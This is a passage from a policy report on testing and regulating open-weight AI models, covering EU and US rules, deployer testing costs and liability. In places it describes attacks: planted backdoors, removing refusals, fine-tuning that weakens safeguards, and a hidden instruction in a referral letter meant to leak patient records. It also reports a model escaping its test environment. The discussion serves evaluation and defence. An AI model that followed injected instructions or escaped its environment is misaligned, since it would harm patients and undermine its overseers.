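| Agents that attackers can hijack | Limit what the agent can do or switch models | Security tests and a clear warning |
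| Planted backdoors | Stop using the model once someone finds the backdoor | A search, although it may miss some |
| Skill at cyberattacks | Fix vulnerable software, but not remove the skill | Worst-case testing |
| Knowledge useful for biological weapons | Screen orders for dangerous materials, but not remove the knowledge | Worst-case testing |
| Ability to make sexual images of children | Take down images and prosecute offenders, but not remove the ability | Worst-case testing, mainly of image models |

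Tse and colleagues similarly distinguish misuse, where someone intends the harm, from accidents, where nobody does. Accidents are usually easier to repair, but a single flaw in a model used by hundreds of products can make them all fail in the same way. A developer can still release a model with such a flaw if it warns deployers, but it would need to test beforehand for flaws that could cause deaths before anyone noticed them.

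An open-weight developer can reduce the harm from a model's cyber skills by giving defenders access to the model some months before it publishes the weights, so that they can find and fix flaws in their software. Such a delay helps less in biology, where vaccines and better screening can take years. A worrying biology result is therefore a stronger reason to withhold the weights altogether, while a similar result in cybersecurity may justify only a delay.

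Tse and colleagues leave the risk of losing control of an AI system off their list because they see no substantial evidence that publishing the weights makes it worse, and they plan to add it if such evidence appears. Developers still need to test for this risk before any release, open or closed. But for now, the main reasons for extra testing of open-weight models are biological and cyber misuse.

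## How do laws and government testing programmes treat openness?

European law exempts open-source developers from some paperwork but still requires them to test their most capable models. The US government went further in August 2026 by leaving open-weight models out of its voluntary review, though mostly for reasons that have little to do with transparency.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets duties for "providers" (usually the developers) of general-purpose AI models. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build products on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53(2) excuses providers of free and open-source models from the first two of these duties.

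Some open-weight models don't qualify. Under Recital 102, one of the paragraphs that explain the law's purpose, the developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use. The licence must also let people freely use, modify and redistribute the model, though it may require them to credit the developer and share their own versions on similar terms. Meta's Llama models would probably fail this test because of their licence's restrictions.

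Open-source developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data because, according to Recital 104, an open release "does not necessarily reveal substantial information on the data set". Islam and Zaman's audit supports this, as it found that open-weight developers rarely disclosed what was in their data.

The exemption also has a drawback for deployers. Under the transparency chapter of the EU's Code of Practice (reproduced in Zacherl 2025, *Code of Practice*), developers who sign must normally answer a deployer's request for necessary information within 14 days, but exempt open-source developers don't have to. A company building on an open-source model may be entitled to less information than a closed-weight developer's customer, although it can test the weights itself.

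None of this relief applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of serious, large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced abilities. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

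Under Recital 104 of the EU AI Act, being transparent and open-source is not "a sufficient reason" to exempt a model with systemic risk from the Act's obligations. EU lawmakers therefore let openness replace some documents but not evaluation. The word "sufficient" still allows openness to be one consideration among several, for instance in deciding how a developer should carry out a duty.

### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

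Article 55 doesn't specify who should do the testing. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (July 2025), gives more detail. Developers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. Meta announced in the same month that it would not sign. Developers that don't sign still have the duties in Article 55, but have to show in some other way that they meet them.

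Developers who sign the Code must complete a full risk assessment before they put a model with systemic risk on the market. Besides running their own tests, they must have qualified, independent evaluators test the model. These evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the model's activations and a version with as few safeguards as possible. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, whereas Apollo Research and AISI had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

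A developer can go without external evaluators in two cases, and publishing the weights is not one of them. In the first, the developer looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. In the second, the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code came out.

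The rule on similarly safe models could save a developer a lot of work. A developer can use it only if they don't foresee the new model causing harm in a materially different way from the reference model. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must not know of any other difference between the models, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

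An open-weight developer would probably struggle to use a closed model as its reference, even if the two models scored the same. The Code lists a model's release method, and how easily attackers can remove its safeguards, among the possible sources of systemic risk. Publishing the weights would let attackers remove refusals and escape monitoring, which is a materially different way to cause harm. An earlier open-weight model would be a better reference.

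Openness can help here, because a developer may use another company's model as a reference only if it has all the information required for a full risk assessment, including the weights. Competitors can download the weights of an open-weight model, but they would usually also need documentation that many open-weight developers don't publish.

Some of the Code's requirements amount to worst-case testing for an open-weight model, though the Code does not use that term. Evaluators must try at least as hard to bring out a model's dangerous abilities as the attackers the developer is worried about would. When a developer relies on safeguards to keep the risk acceptable, evaluators must check whether those safeguards survive attacks such as further training. OpenAI did much of this in its study of gpt-oss a month after the Code came out.

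If the risk is unacceptable, the developer can add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market. The Code also mentions withdrawing or recalling a model, but an open-weight developer can do this only on its own service. The Code recommends staged access as a possible safeguard, including "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially".

Small and medium-sized companies can ask the EU's AI Office for help finding and supporting external evaluators. This partly answers the objection that only a rich company could afford external tests, although the Code doesn't commit the office to paying for them.

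### Where publishing the weights counts

Under the Code, developers can publish a model's weights to give evaluators access after release. They must normally give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning if available, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. They can also provide this access through an API or on supplied hardware. Samwald and colleagues include the access requirement under monitoring after release, so publishing the weights does not replace external evaluation before release.

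Even after release, publishing the weights may not satisfy the Code. If the developer has a "helpful-only" version of the model, the Code calls for access to that too, even though evaluators could try to train the refusals out of the public version. The Code also requires "adequate" access and allows developers to provide it through publication only "as appropriate", so a download may not be enough for evaluators who can't afford to run the model.

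Publishing a model's weights can also reduce the security duties of other developers. The Code exempts a model from its security requirements if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. Protecting the weaker model from theft would achieve little, because thieves could download a better one for free. A developer's security duties for a model also end when it publishes the weights.

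Amazon's Ergo shows how the exemption could work. Ergo scored below Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out first, on the index that Raschka used. If that index were used to compare the models, the Code's security requirements would not have applied to Ergo even before Amazon published it. But the Code doesn't specify how to compare abilities. A model could be worse than Kimi overall but better at biology, so a developer that looked only at overall scores might leave a dangerous model poorly protected.

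This exemption lowers only the security requirements. A closed model that is weaker than a public one still needs external evaluation unless it qualifies as similarly safe. However, each powerful open release can relax the security requirements for every weaker model, which is a good reason to check the open model carefully before its release.

### The US review of frontier models

The US has no law like the AI Act. According to EY (2026), the administration announced on 5 May 2026 that CAISI had made voluntary agreements with several leading developers to test models before release. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a broader review, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026).

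McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) explains that the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers of covered models could then give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require developers to get a licence or advance clearance.

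Officials presented the finished framework to leading AI companies on 4 August. Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026) reported the exemption that day, citing two sources. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that it states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release.

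Outsiders can't tell exactly which closed models the White House framework covers. Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the threshold is classified, and people briefed on the framework said it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part, while Meta and SpaceX might not. Taking part is voluntary, but industry executives thought refusing would be risky, especially if a safety problem came to light later.

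During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employee access and a log of who uses it. These conditions would also suit an open-weight model, because its weights are still private at that stage, so the exemption is a policy choice and not a technical necessity.

### Whether the exemption covers Chinese models

Early reports differed on which open models the exemption covered. Ramkumar reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that it covered those made by American companies, and Hess (2026) repeated this in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*. But The Standard, citing Bloomberg, reported in *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models* that officials had told American companies the government would not test Chinese open-weight models under the framework either.

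Both accounts fit the definition Axios reported. If the framework can cover only closed models, it exempts open-weight models wherever their developers are based. Ramkumar's description of the covered models as closed and made in the US implies the same. The exemption matters more in practice to American developers, because the review depends on cooperation that Chinese companies were unlikely to offer. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

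The exemption might not last. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the framework, cites unnamed people as saying that other open-weight models could face review later if their abilities improved sharply, but it does not make clear which models they meant. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the administration had still not published the framework, so outsiders could not check its wording and might not learn of a change.

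The administration also considered ways to deal with Chinese models without their developers' cooperation. Axios reported that these included making American companies that host the models guarantee their security and accept liability for breaches, requiring licences for access, and advising against using them. These measures would affect who uses a model in the US, but none would give testers a way to examine it before release.

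The exemption also does not stop the government from testing open-weight models in other ways. CAISI and AISI could test Kimi K3 before its weights were published because Moonshot was already selling access to it. If an American developer published the weights on the day it released the model, government testers could test the model beforehand only if the developer offered them access.

### The dispute over the exemption

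The White House has not published its reasons for the exemption, but officials and observers have suggested several. The Standard reports that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, promised support for American open-source AI and said such models have a "tremendous role". Tech Brew (2026) suggested that the administration may have wanted more American open models after the recent attention to Chinese ones. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a few closed companies dominating AI more than it feared Chinese competition.

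As Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) note in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, open models did not yet match the best American ones. That can't justify a separate exemption, because the framework applies only to state-of-the-art models and so already excludes weaker ones. Exempting open-weight models makes a difference only when one meets the threshold, which is when testing would be most useful.

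Industry pressure also seems to have played a part. MacCarthy credits the exemption partly to a campaign led by Nvidia, which makes AI chips and publishes open-weight models, and the newly formed Little Tech Association. The campaign responded to suggestions from some officials that the government might restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged copying from American ones. Microsoft's letter supporting open-weight models comes closest to the argument from transparency, with its claim that wider testing makes models more secure. The other reasons concern competition and innovation, and would apply equally if nobody outside the developer examined the weights.

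MacCarthy agrees with the campaign that a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea. But he argues that the campaign went too far, because a company can be free to publish weights and still have a duty to test the model. Ordinary use of an open-weight model carries risks too. Researchers reported that Kimi K3 had escaped its test environment, although it did not break into anyone else's system. If such behaviour justifies government oversight of closed models, MacCarthy sees no reason to exclude open ones.

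His own proposal goes well beyond the current framework. He wants Congress to require risk assessments for both open and closed models, and the government to ban those that fail. Foreign and domestic models would both have to comply to enter the American market. He also thinks the exemption weakens the American bargaining position in talks with China, because Chinese developers already have access to American users without any review.

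Tony Peng, a reporter on AI, objects that a US ban would stop legitimate American companies and researchers while bad actors abroad downloaded the weights. MacCarthy replies that laws against guns and child sexual abuse images are also imperfect but worthwhile. His reply is convincing for ordinary companies, but less so for the well-resourced attackers who worry Tse and colleagues most. The condition on market access looks more promising than the ban because it would give developers a commercial reason to submit their models before publishing the weights.

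Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser on AI, warned in Axios that the exemption could help Chinese open-source companies, which is probably not what the administration wants. It also gives American developers an odd incentive to publish their weights, since doing so could let them avoid review. Few companies would give up a valuable closed model just to avoid a voluntary 30-day review, but a company already considering an open release might be more inclined to choose it.

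Other critics were more concerned about secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, argued that the framework couldn't protect the public if only technology companies knew what was in it (Fortune, 2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the arrangement "de facto licensing". The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would put federal oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership.

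### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four kinds of control they agreed to set up:

- controls on frontier models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks among others
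- an internal team to check that those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess them
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the work and make sure that someone fixes the problems

In Mascellino's account, the accord does not distinguish between open and closed models. It applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, so it covers Nvidia and Meta even though they publish weights. If Meta releases the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 as planned, and the model counts as a frontier model, the company's controls and its outside auditor should cover it. The same is true of any frontier model that Nvidia publishes.

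In December the companies set dates for these commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each will hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December. They will have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

The December deadline is for hiring an auditor, and the companies have set no date for the auditor to finish. A signatory could hire one on 31 December and publish a model's weights in January before the auditor had examined anything. The accord also doesn't require an outside test of each model before release, so an auditor might find that a company's controls work well in general without measuring what a particular open-weight model could do after an attacker had retrained it.

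Some of the controls don't suit open-weight models well. The signatories agreed to monitor their models during deployment, but they can't monitor downloaded copies, so an auditor would have to focus on what the developer did before release.

Many of the leading open-weight developers also have not signed the accord. Amazon, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba are all absent. The commitments are voluntary and create no new legal duties, although Trump called them morally binding. The accord mentions that it may eventually make sense to turn them into law.

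### American states and China

State laws on frontier developers apply based on the size of the company and the model, not on whether the weights are public. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines deployment as making a model available for others to use, modify or copy, which includes publishing its weights. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework. When they release a frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though they do not have to hire any.

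New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The act has no general exemption for open weights either. But an open-weight developer may never hear about an incident involving a copy it can't monitor, so incident reporting will probably reveal less about open-weight models than about closed ones.

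Illinois's SB 315 goes further. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An annual audit can reveal poor testing practices, but it may come months after a developer has published a model's weights.

A revenue threshold can still favour openness indirectly. A company that gives its models away may earn less than one that sells access to similar models, and so avoid the strictest duties. Meta, Nvidia and Amazon would not benefit, because they earn far more than $500 million. Congress may also temporarily override some of the state laws, as a bipartisan draft bill proposes (Pillsbury, 2026).

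Chinese standards bodies also treat open release as a possible source of risk. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which China's national cybersecurity standards committee helped produce in September 2025, lists the abuse of open-source models as a concern. The framework is guidance, not law, so it does not require Moonshot or Z.ai to have outsiders test a model before they publish its weights.

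The table compares how these rules treat an open-weight release.

| Rules | What publishing the weights changes | External evaluation before release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models without systemic risk | Removes some documentation duties if the model qualifies as open-source | Not required |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, models with systemic risk | Ends security duties and can provide access for evaluators after release | Required of developers who sign the Code, with two exceptions |
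| US framework under the June 2026 order | Removes the model from the review | Voluntary government testing of closed models only |
| White House accord | No stated exemption | External audit of controls, but no required test of each model |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No general exemption | Not required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audit duty depends on the developer's size | Annual audits from 2028, not tied to a release |
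| China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* | Raises concern about misuse | Guidance only |

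## What can deployers test in their own products, and what does it cost?

A company that builds a product on an open-weight model can hire outsiders to test it before anyone uses it, probably for tens of thousands of dollars. These tests can examine one use of the model in much more depth than the model's developer could. But they cover only that use, and companies rarely publish the results.

### Singapore's tests of real products

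Much of the public evidence on product assessments comes from Singapore. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit subsidiary of the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), began pairing companies that had built AI applications with specialist testing firms. Its *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) covers 16 testing firms and 17 applications, including an airport chatbot, a tool that drafts emails to a bank's wealthy clients and a tool that summarises medical reports. Each tester had to be independent of the deployer and test the whole application, not only the model inside it.

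The deployers worried most about inaccurate answers, followed by harmful content and breaches of their industry's rules. The risks they listed did not include help with making weapons.

Many of these tests took a total of 50 to 100 hours of staff time over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. Computing costs seem to have been small, although participants did not report them consistently. The foundation published no fees. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, 50 to 100 hours would cost $10,000 to $20,000. The tests were short partly because deciding what to test took up much of the available time, so most testers ran only a few hundred test cases.

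The programme has been permanent since July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* lists 17 assessments for 2025 and 13 for 2026, including tests of a search tool for lawyers and a chatbot that gives doctors clinical guidance.

Changi General Hospital's medical summariser reads reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples and recommends when each patient should have their next examination. The AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes how SoftServe, a consulting company, compared the tool's output on about 100 anonymised records with answers that hospital staff and medical experts had prepared. SoftServe checked eight facts in each summary, such as the number of polyps, and then checked the recommendation. It also turned the medical guidelines into a program that could work out the correct recommendation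 from the facts.

The work took about 30 hours, or roughly $6,000 at the same assumed rate. SoftServe found that the tool sometimes gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong. Testers who checked only the recommendations would have missed those mistakes, and the same kind of mistake could lead to bad advice for another patient.

The hospital's tool ran on a fine-tuned version of Claude, a closed model, and SoftServe's method did not require access to the weights. This weakens the case for requiring less evaluation from open-weight developers, because if deployers' tests could replace some pre-release testing, they could do so for closed models too. An argument for treating open-weight models differently has to depend on what deployers can do only with the weights.

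### A hospital assistant built on an open-weight model

To see what the weights add, suppose another hospital builds a similar tool by fine-tuning a downloaded 70-billion-parameter model on its own records. The tool can also search a patient's file and book the next appointment. The table gives a possible budget for assessing it. All figures are illustrative estimates, again at $200 an hour.

| Stage | Hours | Cost |
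|---|---|---|
| Define the use and its worst failures | 15 | $3,000 |
| Fix and record the version | 5 | $1,000 |
| Test the fine-tuned model alone | 40 | $8,000 |
| Test the whole product on 300 patient records | 80 | $16,000 |
| Have outsiders attack it | 40 | $8,000 |
| Correct it and retest | 20 | $4,000 |
| Total | 200 | $40,000 |

This is at least twice as much work as many of the Singapore tests, mainly because the tool can take actions and the hospital checks more records. Computing adds little to the cost. The model would fit on four Nvidia H100 processors, and if each rents for $3 an hour, 100 hours of testing would cost $1,200.

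The hospital's doctors first list the mistakes that would matter most, such as missing a large polyp, mixing up two patients or booking an appointment three years late. An off-the-shelf measure of summary quality might count every missing detail equally, even though leaving out the number of polyps could make a summary useless. The hospital also has to decide how many mistakes it can accept. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide based partly on the Singapore tests, explains that no single passing mark suits every application, so each organisation must set its own. It is best to set the mark before testing, so that a disappointing score doesn't influence the choice.

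Next, the hospital records exactly what it is testing, including the weights, software, settings, instructions, filters and connected databases. Open weights make this easier, since the hospital keeps its own copy of the model. With a closed model, the provider could retire the tested version, and the hospital would then have to assess the replacement.

### How harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards

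The hospital then tests the fine-tuned model alone, without the product's filters, and compares it with the original. It can't rely on the developer's safety tests because fine-tuning may have weakened the model's safeguards, even unintentionally.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples made a model much less safe. Software that screens training data for harmful text can't prevent this, because harmless data, such as the hospital's colonoscopy reports, would pass the screen.

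Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers, could weaken a model's safety training. According to *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026), other researchers have since seen the same problem in several model families and in models adapted to medicine, finance and law.

One explanation is that a model can forget its earlier training as it learns something new. Another is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A model may have learned to start its reply to a dangerous request with an apology, which leads to a refusal. If fine-tuning teaches it to start every reply with a summary instead, it may no longer apologize or go on to refuse.

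The choice of fine-tuning examples also affects a model's safety. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which He and colleagues selected harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in the model's internal representations or had similar effects on its training. Fine-tuning on these examples weakened the model's safety. Two hospitals that fine-tune the same model on different records could therefore end up with different safeguards, so neither could rely on the other's test results.

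Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) write in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that the original developer can't predict the effects of every modification, and that a company that modifies the model may know too little about the original to find the new risks.

Checking for weakened refusals is fairly cheap. The hospital can send a few hundred harmful requests to both the original and the fine-tuned model and count how many each refuses. If the fine-tuned model refuses fewer, the hospital can add examples of good refusals to its training data, train for less time, or try the original model with better instructions. It then has to test again, because any of these changes could make the summaries worse.

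Lost refusals are more worrying in a public chatbot than in a colonoscopy tool, because doctors are unlikely to ask the tool how to make a weapon. The hospital should still check whether its model has become more likely to reveal private records or follow suspicious instructions, since the tool has access to patient files.

The same 40 hours also have to cover a basic search for planted triggers, including any that were already in the original model.

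### Testing the whole product

Testers now run the complete tool, with its instructions, filters, patient files and booking system. IMDA distinguishes output testing, which checks what the user receives, from component testing, which checks the parts. A tool may give a correct answer after finding the wrong document, and only a component test would reveal this. To trace a mistake, testers can remove one part at a time or replace the fine-tuned model with the original.

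Access to the weights can help doctors decide which summaries to check, because it reveals the probabilities the model gives to possible answers. The Changi case study suggests using these as a measure of the model's confidence and sending doubtful cases to a person. However, the model can give a wrong answer a high probability, so the hospital would need to test how well the probabilities predict mistakes.

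The number of records limits what the hospital can conclude. If testers find no serious mistakes in 100 randomly chosen records, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3%. With 300 records, that figure falls to 1%. Preparing correct answers for 300 records, at ten minutes each, takes 50 hours of expert time, which is most of the budget for this stage.

Catching very rare failures takes far more test cases. If a failure occurs 0.01% of the time, it takes about 92,000 prompts to be 99.99% confident of seeing it at least once. In a guest article for the pilot report, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing company Guardrails AI estimates that about 10,000 are enough, and IMDA repeats this figure, but 10,000 prompts give only a 63% chance.

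Generating that many answers would cost about $460 at Moonshot's price for Kimi K3.1 Pro's output, if each is 500 tokens long. But having a person check each answer for one minute would take more than 1,500 hours and cost about $307,000 at $200 an hour. Most testers in Singapore therefore used language models as judges, and many had people check some of the judgements. Leigh Bates of the accounting firm PwC warns in the same report that a judge may be biased if it comes from the same family as the model it judges, although PwC had not seen this in its own assessments.

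Finding suitable test data was the most common difficulty in Singapore, affecting 13 of the 17 applications. A product not yet in use has no real conversations to draw on. For *Resaro’s Bias Audit*, which assessed a tool that writes testimonials, the testing firm Resaro had to make up a sample of the requests it expected users to send.

A hospital can also test the tool in daily work before relying on it. The *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* describes trials in which British testers ran medical AI products alongside doctors, using real, anonymised patient data, but nobody used the output to make decisions about patients. Such trials can reveal problems that tests on old records would miss, such as a summary that is accurate but takes doctors too long to check.

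### Attacking, correcting and retesting

After these tests, the hospital asks outsiders to attack the tool. They might give it a referral letter containing a hidden instruction to reveal another patient's records or cancel an appointment. In Singapore, the testing company Vulcan tried to make a manufacturer's internal chatbot disclose confidential information. Advai, another tester, improved its attacks on a fact-checking tool by learning how the tool passed work from one step to the next.

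With a copy of the weights, attackers can also use their own computers to prepare attacks, without slowing down the hospital's system. In five of the Singapore cases, testers had trouble with access to an application's interface or with its speed. But attackers would still need to try the final attacks on the complete product, because a filter might stop an attack that works on the model alone.

The hospital can change the filters, limit what the tool can do or retrain the model. For example, it could let the tool suggest appointments but require a staff member to confirm them. Filters from another product may not work well. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Reflections, Insights and Readiness for 2026* reports that Fourtitude and Dynamo AI tested a customer-service chatbot and concluded that deployers can't simply copy filters from one setting to another. The hospital also needs to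 check that the new filters don't block ordinary medical questions.

Every correction makes the earlier results less reliable. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks as the model, software and users' behaviour change. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers retest the affected parts after a material change to the training data, training methods, architecture or tools, and the same rule would suit deployers. The hospital controls when its model changes, but its medical guidelines, record formats and patients will change anyway.

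Repeating the full $40,000 assessment after each small change would be wasteful. The hospital could instead run automated tests after every change and bring back the doctors and outside attackers after major ones. SumatoSoft's *A private LLM compliance copilot for a European digital bank* describes a similar arrangement for a real product built on a fine-tuned open model. The model drafts reports on suspicious transactions, an analyst reviews and signs them, and an automated system checks output quality at every release. SumatoSoft is a software company describing its own work, and it gives no test results.

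### What deployers can do better than developers

The hospital can test its tool more thoroughly than the model's developer could because it has only one use to consider. It knows what its records look like, which mistakes could hurt patients and who will read the summaries. A developer releasing a model for thousands of uses can't prepare a test like this for each one.

A company that sells the tool can also spread the cost across its customers. If it sells to 50 hospitals, a $40,000 assessment costs $800 per hospital. Each hospital would still need some tests of its own, because its reports may use different abbreviations or leave out different details.

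The hospital can also give an assessor the weights without asking the developer, whereas a hospital using a closed model would usually need the provider's help. Access to the weights may help with a difficult problem, such as a summariser that fails only for certain patients.

But many of the obstacles that testers met in Singapore were on the deployers' side, and publishing the model's weights would not have removed them. Privacy and security rules restricted access to data, instructions and sometimes the application itself, and some applications kept no record of what happened between the input and the answer. The AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Management Institution x LatticeFlow AI* (2025) reports that getting access to the parts of the application was one of the main difficulties.

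### Repeated, skipped and secret tests

If 200 companies build products on the same model, many will want to know the same things, such as how easily attackers can hijack it and whether it has planted triggers. They could each investigate separately or rely on one shared evaluation.

Suppose each company separately spent 40 hours testing the model, as the hospital does. At $200 an hour, these tests would cost $1.6 million. A shared evaluation might cost $450,000, the middle of the range that Brundage and colleagues give for their most basic audit. Their audits are for closed-weight developers and also cover company practices, so this figure is only a rough guide. If each company then spent ten hours checking its own fine-tuned version, the total would rise by $400,000 to $850,000.

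| | 200 separate evaluations | One shared evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the original model | Included below | $450,000 |
| Each company's own tests of the model | 200 × $8,000 = $1.6 million | 200 × $2,000 = $400,000 |
| Total | $1.6 million | $850,000 |

On these estimates, sharing becomes cheaper once more than 75 companies use the model. It also allows much deeper testing, because the shared budget would pay one team for 2,250 hours, enough to retrain the model and look for rare problems. Working separately, 200 teams would mostly repeat the same 40 hours. The hospital would still have to do its other 160 hours of work, because nobody else can test how the tool handles its records.

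Each company saves only $6,000 from the shared evaluation, so none has a reason to spend $450,000 on it, and each would prefer to let the others pay. The developer or a government could fund it more easily than 200 companies that may not know of one another. If the developer pays for it before release, the first users also benefit.

Small firms may not test at all. Partnership on AI's *Closing the Assurance Divide* (2026), which focuses on developing countries, warns that assessing AI takes time, infrastructure and scarce expertise, and that the market gives companies too little reason to do it. A start-up with ten customers may not have $40,000 to spend, and a rival that skips testing can charge less. Williams and colleagues note that regulation can be especially burdensome for smaller companies, so requiring every deployer to commission a full assessment could drive some of them out of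 the market.

Free guidance and public funding can help deployers test their products. IMDA's *AI Safety Track Team CREX* describes a company that received mentoring and used IMDA's guide to identify risks in its hotel-booking product, such as invented figures for carbon emissions. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, the organisers introduce deployers to testers for free and are working towards paying part of the testers' fees.

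Companies also keep most findings private. The organisers of the Singapore pilot did not ask to see the results, and participants in the continuing scheme have to publish only limited details of how they tested. This probably makes companies more willing to take part. It also means that another hospital can learn from Changi's case study how to test a summariser, but not how often Changi's summariser made mistakes. If a deployer discovers a flaw in the original model and tells nobody, every other company using the model has to find it independently. Deployers could publish such flaws without revealing anything about their own products.

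Secrecy also makes it harder for customers to judge the testers, whom the deployers usually pay. Dave and colleagues point out that evaluators may have a conflict of interest when they take money from the companies they assess. The Singapore scheme does not certify the products it tests. In 2026 Singapore announced a programme to accredit testers, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026*. The programme should at least help deployers find competent testers.

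### Whether a product audit requires an audit of the model

Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model it builds on. They make this point in explaining why their proposal focuses on developers, whose improvements can benefit every product built on their models.

The argument is convincing for rare or hidden problems. If the original model has a planted trigger, the hospital could test 300 records without setting it off. If the developer trained the model on well-known medical tests, its scores on those tests may mislead the hospital in choosing a model. The hospital has neither the training data nor the developer's internal records, and it can't make up for that in 40 hours.

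The argument is weaker for common mistakes in ordinary use. If the tool gets one summary in ten wrong on a fair sample of the hospital's records, that is good evidence about the tool even if nobody has audited the developer. Open weights also let the hospital's assessors do some of the missing evaluation of the original model. A product assessment can therefore be useful without an audit of the model, but it justifies less confidence about failures the testers didn't see.

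Few open-weight models currently give deployers a sound basis for their own assessments, since only one of the 37 model families that Paskov and colleagues reviewed met all their criteria for evaluation. The $40,000 the hospital spends protects its own patients, but not the victims of people who download the model to cause harm.

Deployers can, however, put pressure on developers. A hospital choosing between two models of similar quality could pick the one with a published outside evaluation, or require one before buying a product. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include audits in their purchasing rules, particularly for health and defence. Pressure from buyers is strongest on developers that earn money from business customers. A developer that gives its weights away and sells nothing to the hospital would lose much less by ignoring it.

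## Who is answerable when a product built on an open model causes harm?

A company has more reason to pay for an assessment if it is liable for the harm its product causes. In the EU, the company that sells the finished product is usually liable, while a developer that gives its weights away may owe the victims nothing. American law also puts pressure on sellers to assess their products, but less predictably.

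Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights for free. A second company, the modifier, fine-tunes the model on medical text and licenses the result to a third company, the seller. The seller builds it into a tool that reads colonoscopy reports and recommends when patients should have their next colonoscopy. The tool misses a large polyp in one patient's report and recommends waiting three years, and the patient's cancer goes undetected.

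### When a modifier takes on a developer's duties

The AI Act places the duties for general-purpose models on the developer. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, a modifier takes on these duties, as the provider of a new model, only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the modification must use more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

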